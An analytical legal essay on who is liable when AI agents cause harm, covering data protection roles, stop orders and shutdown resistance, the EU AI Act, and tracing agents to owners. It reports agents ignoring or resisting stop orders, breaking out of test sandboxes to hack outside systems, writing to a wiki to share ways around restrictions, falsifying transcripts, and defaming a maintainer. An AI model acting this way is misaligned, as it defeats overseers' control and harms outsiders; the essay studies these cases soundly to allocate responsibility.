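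The model provider is a processor if it handles the emails only on the insurer's instructions. If it keeps them to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. As a processor, it has to keep its own service secure and report any breach it discovers. On these facts it may have broken neither duty, even though the model's training helps to explain why the agent believed the stranger. The customer could argue that appropriate security for a mail agent includes a check on recipients. But if the insurer had downloaded the model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have handled none of the data and had no GDPR duties for this email. This is a weakness in the law, because the company best placed to change how the agent behaves may fall outside it.

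The employee acts under the insurer's authority and is therefore neither a controller nor a processor, although an employee who takes data for private purposes, as in the Morrisons case, does become a controller. The employee may break the insurer's rules by failing to review the reply, but the customer's claim is still against the insurer. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability just by showing that someone under its authority ignored its instructions. The insurer presumably has no better excuse when an agent ignores an instruction never to send out medical information.

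The stranger is the most clearly at fault. Someone who obtains medical details to commit fraud becomes a controller with no lawful basis for having them. In the UK, it is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent. But the customer will usually pursue the insurer, because the stranger is hard to find.

### The same agent in a private home

Suppose instead that a private person runs the agent on a personal mailbox, and the same trick exposes the heart condition of a friend who had written about it. The agent's owner is probably exempt from the GDPR, because answering personal mail is a purely personal activity. The owner would then have no duty under the GDPR to secure the mailbox, report the breach or pay compensation, although the friend has lost as much privacy as the insurer's customer did.

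The exemption for personal use does not cover companies that supply the means for it, so a provider that hosts the agent still has duties. It is harder to tell whether the provider is a controller or a processor, because a processor acts for a controller, and the owner, who would otherwise be the controller, is outside the regulation. If the provider decides what the agent stores and whom it can message, there is a good case for treating it as a controller. The Spanish guidelines leave domestic use aside but note that it may still raise compliance issues.

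The owner could lose the exemption by running a small business from the same mailbox. It is less clear whether the owner would lose it if the agent posted the friend's details publicly. Lindqvist chose to publish her page, whereas an agent's owner could argue that their own activity had remained private.

The friend might have a claim under other laws, such as English law on misuse of private information. In 2021, however, the High Court held that a retailer had not misused customers' data merely by failing to keep hackers out. The friend would argue that the friend's case is different because the agent sent the email, and the owner would reply that the agent's act was not the owner's.

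### Data that nobody meant the agent to take

In both examples, someone had deliberately given the agent access to the mailbox, but OpenAI's agents reportedly reached data that nobody at the company had meant them to touch. According to Stanciuc, California alleges that some of them got into other organisations' employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The customer records taken in one of Anthropic's tests raise the same problem. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' conduct by September 26. It was also reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

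Under the GDPR, each of those organisations would remain the controller of its own records and be responsible for its own security. It is less clear whether OpenAI became a controller too. OpenAI could argue that it did not, because a controller decides why and how to process data, and nobody at OpenAI had decided anything about these employees.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in the Google Spain case in 2014. Google said that its search engine did not distinguish personal data from other content on the web pages it indexed, but the court still held that Google was a controller. OpenAI likewise chose the purpose of its tests and training runs, and chose the agents that carried them out. The comparison is imperfect because Google meant to index those pages, while OpenAI did not mean to enter other companies' systems.

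OpenAI might also point to a 2023 ruling that a controller can't be fined for what its processor does if the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to it. But a processor that acts without the controller's agreement becomes a controller, so somebody still owes the duties. An agent can't become a controller, so if its independence excused the company running it, nobody would owe the duties for the copied records. That is a strong reason to treat the company as the controller.

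OpenAI is more clearly a controller once its staff find the records in their logs, because it then decides whether to keep, study or delete them. The GDPR may still not apply. It generally covers a company outside the EU only if the processing is connected with an EU office, with offering goods or services to people in the EU, or with monitoring their behaviour. An American test in which an agent comes across a German firm's staff list may meet none of these conditions.

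OpenAI's role is much easier to identify in a leak reported on September 25. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses consumers' data in training unless they opt out, so the company had chosen both to collect the images and to use them. OpenAI says it removes names and contact details before using the data. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but a photograph of a recognisable face is not anonymous. OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people.

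Australia's Medicare case may not have involved personal data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or other personal information. The California Attorney General alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, but this does not mean that an agent read anyone's records.

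OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, but the company did not email Services Australia until September 10, at least 29 days later. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. If the agent took no personal data, even a 72-hour rule like the GDPR's would not have required notice. But Services Australia had to rely on OpenAI's own review to know whether the agent had taken any.

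### What regulators have said and opened

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and said the company should have contacted government officials directly.

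Australia already has relevant law. Its privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, worries that AI companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already" (quoted in White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The Privacy Act requires organisations that hold personal information to take reasonable steps to protect it, a duty that falls most naturally on the organisation whose systems the agent enters. Individuals can also sue for a serious invasion of privacy if it was intentional or reckless. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the law firm Sparke Helmore, warns that claimants may be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did or whether it was reckless. Court orders to disclose documents could help, but claimants would still face the difficulty of proving a state of mind, which the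 GDPR's duties largely avoid.

In a January 2026 report, the UK's ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. The report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI* noted. The regulator took a firmer line on October 8, when its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about their tests. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) emphasised that the ICO had not found any of them in breach. It also noted the ICO's admission that current training methods make compliance technically difficult, an issue the ICO was raising with the government.

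The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has not yet settled who counts as the controller. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a call for evidence covering this question, among others, closed on November 20 and will inform a statutory code. A week before the deadline, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

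Spain's regulator has published more detailed guidelines, but they do not settle the matter either. They call for a specific analysis of roles when an agent uses outside services, and for controllers to document where the data goes, according to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*. They also list shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor as a threat to data protection. In the insurer's case, that would rule out blaming only the employee who failed to check the reply.

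### The United States and the need to show injury

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a data breach notification law, but these laws typically cover only listed types of data, such as a name combined with a social security number or medical information. In California, a breach of only names, birth dates and addresses does not trigger the duty to notify. That duty generally falls on the business that owns the data, so a hacked employer may have to warn its staff about an intrusion that only the AI company fully understands.

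The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that these can include poor data security. State attorneys general have similar powers, which California is using against OpenAI. An agency can bring such a case without finding a victim who is willing to sue, but any penalties normally go to the government.

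Private plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only by the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, because an error that stayed in the agency's files had not concretely harmed the rest. The insurer's customer would have a fairly strong position under this rule because a stranger received the medical details. Employees whose records an agent copied into OpenAI's logs would have more difficulty if nobody else ever saw the records. They could argue that they face a higher risk of identity theft, but federal courts disagree about when such a risk is enough.

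California law lets consumers, including employees, claim a sum set by statute, originally $100 to $750 per incident, without proving a financial loss. But they can claim only against a business whose poor security exposed their data, which here would more likely be the hacked employer than OpenAI. These claims also cover only certain kinds of data, which do not include a name combined with a birth date and an address.

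## Agents that keep going after an order to stop

In most of the cases so far, nobody ordered the agent to stop while it was doing the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face. But sometimes a person notices in time and tells the agent to stop, and it continues anyway.

An agent that keeps going after an order to stop may be defying the order, as people often say, or its off switch may be broken. Different people are responsible in each case.

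### Three reasons a stop order fails

A stop order can go either to the model or to the software that runs it. The model receives the order as more text, and the agent stops only if the model responds by stopping. The software can refuse to run any more of the model's commands. Someone who types "stop" into a chat window may not know which will receive it.

| What went wrong | Whose choice is chiefly in question | Evidence that would show it |
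|---|---|---|
| The order never reached the agent or had no effect on it | The developer that designed the stop command, or the deployer that set up the connection | Message logs, and whether the order appears in the text the model received |
| The agent received the order and put its task first | The developer that trained the model, and a deployer that relied on the model to obey | The order in the model's input, followed by more work on the task |
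| The agent acted against the means of stopping it | The developer, for the model's tendencies, and the deployer, if the agent's permissions reached the switch | Changes to the switch or its settings that the task did not require |

Shutdown resistance means acting to prevent or delay being stopped, whatever the reason. An agent is resisting if it puts its task ahead of an order to stop or tampers with its shutdown switch, but not if it never received the order.

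The user's choices matter most when instructions conflict. A user who writes "don't stop until every invoice is paid" and later sends "stop for now" leaves the agent to decide which order to follow. Logs are better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but they can show that a message arrived without showing that the model treated it as an order from someone entitled to give one.

### The Meta researcher's inbox

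Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting them. According to her post of February 23, 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of her screenshot, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails.

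Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and that her instruction to wait got lost in the process. That explains why the agent began deleting, but something else seems to have failed too, because her later messages did not stop it.

Yue's agent may have kept going because OpenClaw did not recognize her messages as stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* changed which messages end a run. Previously, the whole message had to be "/stop" or one of six single words, such as "stop", "abort" or "wait", so none of Yue's messages would have qualified. A test release numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to OpenClaw (2026). The explanation for her case is an inference, because Yue did not say which version she was using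 or name this as the cause.

Her messages may also have reached the model. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the current version normally sends anything that isn't a recognised stop phrase to the model before its next step. If the February version did the same, the model may have received three clear orders to stop and carried on, which would make this a case of shutdown resistance as well as a badly designed command.

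OpenClaw's developers had chosen a stop command that a person in a panic could easily get wrong. They still require an exact match, so "stop deleting my email" is not accepted. This is presumably because ordinary messages often contain the word "stop". Yue, who was both deployer and user, called her part a "rookie mistake". She had grown overconfident after the same routine worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She had also let the agent delete emails when she only wanted suggestions. If she had given it read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

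Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a rule requiring it to get approval before acting, but it could lose or ignore that instruction too.

### Palisade Research's tests in 2025

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested thirteen models on a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

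How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on whether they had been told to allow it. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, without such an instruction, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told more clearly to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

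The 88% to 95% range is therefore weak evidence of disobedience. The models were notified that something was about to interrupt their task, but nobody had told them to allow it. Grok 4's 72% is much stronger evidence because it came after a direct instruction to allow the interruption.

Thorstad, who doubts that such results support fears of an AI catastrophe, notes that this was one study of one harmless task and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from one model. This is a reasonable objection to a general claim about AI, but it would have been less useful to a company running Grok 4 in 2025, which needed to know about that model.

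### Measurements on newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models in *ShutdownMod*. They cut each recorded programming session at a chosen point, inserted an order to stop and noted how the agent responded. They ran 63,000 trials, using six versions of the order. Some sessions came from two standard sets of test tasks, and others from real developers' work. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from their authorised operator.

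With this check available, agents failed to stop in 3.6% of trials on the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, 0.8% on the other set of test tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. In an earlier round on the test tasks, without signatures, most models did much worse. The researchers also planted stop orders in files the agents read, as an outside attacker might, and the correct response was to ignore them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, where agents failed to stop most often.

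| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

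When Fable 5 had no way to check orders, it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but also nearly all the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone, so an outsider could halt a company's work by leaving a stop order in a spreadsheet. A deployer that gives its agent no way to verify orders must accept one of these weaknesses, and shares the responsibility when the agent obeys a planted order or ignores a genuine one.

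In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some agents wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was almost spent, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly. On both sets of test tasks, most agents that failed to stop kept working without refusing, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss them.

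The figures probably overstate the problem in one respect, because in 18.5% of the classified failures in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing. They may also leave out part of the problem, since the test covers only what an agent does once an order arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score.

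### Survival, confusion or zeal for the task

Some theorists expect agents to protect themselves, because an agent that has been switched off can't achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad replies that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh self-protection.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes experiments in a version of Palisade's maths test. The experiments counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared. With no instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. It did so in 84% when told in advance to comply, and in every run when the instruction made clear that shutdown came before everything else, even if the researchers added that a newer model would replace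 it. It never resisted a shutdown that came after it had finished its task.

The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. This is persuasive for the models it tested, which also included o3 and o4-mini. However, the team did not test Grok 4, which had kept resisting under Palisade's clarified instruction, and it accepted that a mild preference for self-preservation could still exist.

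One critic replied beneath the post that clear instructions may only override the model's reasoning. On this view, the model still works out that being switched off would defeat its goal, but complies because it currently gives more weight to instructions. A member of the team answered that reasoning about one assigned task was enough to explain the results, without supposing that training had given the model a general drive to keep running. Palisade itself attributes the resistance to the unfinished task in its published paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

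Zeal for the task seems to explain most of the evidence best. Confusion cannot explain why agents verified an order and then wrote that their work came first. But researchers at two University of California campuses reported that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro acted to keep other models from being shut down, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026). Nobody had told the models to do this. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers suggested two possible reasons: the models might be copying the way humans protect others, or they might be avoiding what looked like harm to another agent. Neither idea fits neatly with zeal for a task.

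The reason an agent ignores a stop order affects the choice of remedy. A user can fix confusing instructions, and a developer can train a model to drop its task when told. A real survival drive would be more worrying because clear instructions might stop working as models improve. But responsibility for an accident can be assigned without knowing why the agent kept going. The owner of a lorry whose brakes fail one time in twenty knows enough to keep it off the road, even if mechanics disagree about the cause. Likewise, a company that knows its agent sometimes ignores stop orders needs a switch that works even when the agent doesn't comply.

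### Keeping a switch, using it and warning others

Few laws mention a duty to keep an agent stoppable, but ordinary negligence law probably creates one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible acts by agents foreseeable. A responsible director therefore could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They are promoting their own system for limiting and revoking authority, but their argument about foreseeability doesn't depend on it.

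An independent switch must work without the agent's help, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Cancelling the agent's credentials is often the simplest way to stop it. If the agent has started other agents, the deployer has to cancel theirs too. Blycha and colleagues note that Nvidia, the chipmaker, now sells a platform that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware. As such products spread, it becomes harder to argue that an independent switch costs too much.

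Stopping an agent suddenly can cause damage. If an agent is halted while moving records between two databases, some records may end up in neither. This risk can justify letting the agent finish a step or save its work first, but the deployer should decide this in advance, because an agent that judges for itself when it is safe to stop may never stop.

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone is willing to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run in June 2026 but chose not to. A deployer that ignores a warning is usually in a weaker legal position than one that never received it, because a court can see what the deployer knew and when.

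The duty to warn others is less settled. American courts often require people who have created a continuing danger of physical harm to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if they created the danger without fault. It is unclear whether this duty covers danger to data. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning. A developer has far more control over its agent than a therapist has over a patient. But an agent on the internet could harm almost anyone, and California courts have generally limited this duty to victims the therapist could identify. That limit matters less when a developer finds a particular company's passwords in its agent's files, because it can then easily identify the victim.

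Deployers also protect themselves by warning outsiders when they revoke an agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues point out that revoking that authority does not automatically end the agent's apparent authority, on which outsiders who have had no notice may rely. A supplier that has filled an agent's orders for months may be able to hold the company to an order the agent places after its authority is revoked.

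Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Developers must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report goes to the state's emergency office, so it may not reach the people at risk.

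### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with stopping more directly. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and, where appropriate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

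These duties apply only to certain uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit or running critical infrastructure. They usually don't cover an agent that sorts email or writes software, even if it can delete a company's database. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

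Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power most agents. Their developers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must also test their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers except Meta have signed it. These duties do not require a stop button in every agent, because they apply to the model, not to the product a deployer builds around it.

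The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. In its first requests to developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing to answer or giving misleading answers can itself lead to a fine.

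On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's hacks. Reuters relayed the report the same day, and Cyprus News Agency carried it in Greek in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

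Some lawyers think the case could fail because the Act exempts research. The exemption covers testing a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. OpenAI could make this argument most easily for its internal research model, which it never intended to release. The argument would be much weaker for any model that was already on sale when it was tested.

The Commission could reply in two ways. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply because the agents reached real companies, and the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions". This second argument looks weaker, because the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins.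 The first would be stronger still if the company was selling other models with the same tendencies at the time.

### A deployer that could only ask

Suppose a firm manages bookings for several hundred small hotels and uses an agent to remove duplicates. The developer has published tests in which the agent carried on after 4% of stop orders. The firm can stop the agent only by sending it a message. The agent shares a login with the live booking system, so nobody can cut off its access without locking out every hotel.

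One evening the agent starts cancelling genuine bookings. A manager notices within five minutes and tells it to stop. The agent replies that it has nearly finished and keeps cancelling for another 40 minutes.

Suppose the firm expects to need to stop the agent five times a year. At a 4% failure rate, it should expect 0.2 failures a year. Each failure would cost the hotels $500,000, but a separate login that staff could cancel would limit the loss to $100,000. The login would therefore reduce the hotels' expected losses by 0.2 × $400,000, or $80,000 a year. If it costs $15,000 a year to run, the firm was careless under Judge Hand's test not to have one.

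The separate login would save more than it costs even if, as the firm might object, the developer's tests were artificial and real agents behave better. If only 1% of stop orders failed, it would still save $20,000 a year.

The missing switch caused only part of the loss, because staff could not have used it before the manager noticed the problem. The hotels would need another ground to claim for the first five minutes. They might argue that the firm should have capped how many bookings the agent could cancel without approval. The manager gave a clear order promptly and deserves little blame.

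Publishing the tests helps the developer, because the firm can't say it wasn't warned. But the hotels would have a good argument that the developer was careless too if its advertising promised an agent that stops whenever a customer tells it to, or if the product left no practical way to give the agent its own login. They might also argue that the product was defective. If the developer had known about the 4% and kept it secret, the firm would have had far more reason to trust its messages, and the developer would bear most of the responsibility for the 40 minutes.

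Now suppose the firm had set up a separate login and the agent had interfered with it. The firm would have taken the obvious precaution, and the dispute would be about why the agent could reach the login's settings. If the firm had given the agent administrator rights that the job didn't need, the firm would still be largely responsible. If the agent had broken through a properly configured barrier, the hotels would have a stronger case against the developer, particularly if the developer's tests had shown the same behaviour and the developer had published only the figure for ignored messages.

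## Proving whose agent it was and whose decision caused the harm

The hotels in that example know which firm ran the agent and which company made it, but someone harmed by an agent on the open internet may know only an account name. To win a claim, they must identify the agent, link it to a person or company, reconstruct what it did and show that somebody's choice caused the harm.

### The account called MJ Rathbun

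In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wants every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. The agent then published a post attacking his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

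The agent was easy to identify because the account that attacked Shambaugh had also offered the code, but the agent's owner was much harder to find. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the owner came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, calling the project a "social experiment". The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The owner had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh got an apology but, because the owner was still anonymous, had nobody to sue.

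American courts let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand account records from the platform. Because unmasking a critic can threaten free speech, courts usually first require evidence that the claim is sound. A California appeals court did so in *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a libel case. The records may still lead only to a disposable email address. Suing the platform instead seldom works, since federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

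Explaining the agent's conduct is a separate problem. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered whether a person had told the agent to retaliate or the behaviour had grown out of its "soul" document. This file describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. The owner claims not to have ordered the post or read it before publication.

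Shambaugh thought it made little difference which explanation was right, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. That is a fair point about the danger, but the difference matters a great deal for liability, because an owner who ordered a false attack published it deliberately, while one who knew nothing about it was at most careless. Dated copies of the soul document and the agent's instructions could probably settle the question, but the owner controls them.

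### Following the traces to a company

A large group of agents leaves more evidence than a single one. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed tasks that required online research. They apparently had permission to read the internet but not to write to it, yet they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

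About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reported that 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The timing was more revealing, because internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21 and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from some edits in early July.

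A civil court requires only that a fact be more likely true than not, so this evidence would probably have been enough. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

The evidence about RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, is less direct. Agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by the agents' behavior, because they had fetched the same kind of files as the wiki agents and used similar tricks. A prankster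 could have put "oai" in the package names, but would have struggled to imitate the wiki agents almost four months before anyone described them.

Knowing whose agents they were doesn't establish how much harm they did. Some packages tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw in RubyGems, but Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether any succeeded.

### Logs, identifiers and a register of agents

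A log of an agent's instructions, outputs and commands would let an investigator reconstruct most of what happened, if the agent cannot rewrite it. After the Hugging Face attack, Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. A deployer can guard against this by immediately copying each entry to a machine the agent cannot reach. But the log of an agent that handles email will contain other people's email, so the deployer also has to protect the log and eventually delete it.

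If an agent's requests carried an identifier, a website could see which agent it was dealing with. Blycha and colleagues note that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. With such a register, Shambaugh could have asked a court to make the registry name the agent's owner, much as a hit-and-run victim uses a number plate to trace the driver.

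Agent identifiers also make it possible to track people. If websites pooled their records of these identifiers, they could learn what a person's agent had looked up, from medical symptoms to job advertisements. The registry could issue a different identifier for each website and keep the list that connects them. That would prevent most of the tracking, but the list would be a tempting target for thieves and governments.

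Open-source software creates a harder problem, because anyone can download OpenClaw, pair it with a downloadable model and remove the code that sends the identifier. People who plan to misuse an agent are the most likely to remove that code. A website could turn away unregistered agents, but an agent can pose as a human, so the website would have to check its human visitors too. Many open-source projects accept work from strangers, some of whom have good reasons for staying anonymous. Requiring registration only for agents that spend money or publish software would be less intrusive, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, whose attacker published a blog post.

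### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Once the people involved are known, the claimant has to show that their choices caused the harm. Suppose a developer's agents attack a stranger's server during a test. The developer left one path to the internet open, and the vendor that supplied the test environment left a second one open. Some agents used the first path and others used the second, and either group alone could have done all the damage. The company that deployed the agents had left out a monitor that would have stopped both groups.

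Under the usual test, "but for" causation, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The deployer's conduct clearly meets this test, because the monitor would have prevented the attack. But the developer can argue that the agents would have got out through the vendor's path anyway, and the vendor can say the same about the developer's. If courts applied only this test, the developer and the vendor would both escape liability, because each one's carelessness was enough to let the agents out without the other's.

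When several events would each have been enough to cause the harm, courts avoid that result by treating each one as a cause. In 1920 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a railway over a fire that had merged with others before reaching the claimant's property, even though the other fires might have destroyed the property anyway. California courts similarly ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

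The result changes if the agents used only the developer's path. The vendor was still careless, but its open path did no damage. If the logs don't show which path the agents used, the claimant might rely on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so California's Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that he was not responsible. This rule helps only when the claimant has found everyone who might have caused the injury, and it would not let Shambaugh sue every user of OpenClaw.

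"But for" causation always involves guessing what would have happened in other circumstances. With an agent, experts can sometimes test the guess by replaying the episode. Suppose the agent causes the harm in nine of ten replays when its instructions lack a certain warning, and in three of ten when they include it. The warning would have prevented about six of every nine harmful runs, so it would more likely than not have prevented the actual harm.

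Such a test needs the same model, instructions and files the agent had when it wrote the post. Rathbun's owner had switched between models, and the agent could edit its own soul document, so even the owner might be unable to recreate those conditions.

### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

A later act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability if it was independent and unexpected enough. After the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica published an article containing false quotations from him, which it later admitted AI had fabricated. Rathbun's owner helped bring about that article, but Ars Technica decided to publish it without checking the quotations. A court would probably hold the owner responsible for the original post at most, not for the false quotations.

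A developer might argue that an agent's own choice interrupts the chain in the same way. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) seems to support this. It places responsibility "downstream", with whoever accepts an input and acts on it, because that party could have refused. On this view, a language model only recommends a command, and the agent software is responsible for running it.

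Taken literally, the principle would excuse the model's developer from almost everything and blame DSEWiki for accepting the agents' edits. But Burgess gives an agent's owner ultimate responsibility for it and accepts that negligence can shift the balance, although he would leave responsibility with the agent where nobody can practically trace it further. The theory is useful for describing who could have refused, but it leaves out what each party had a duty to prevent.

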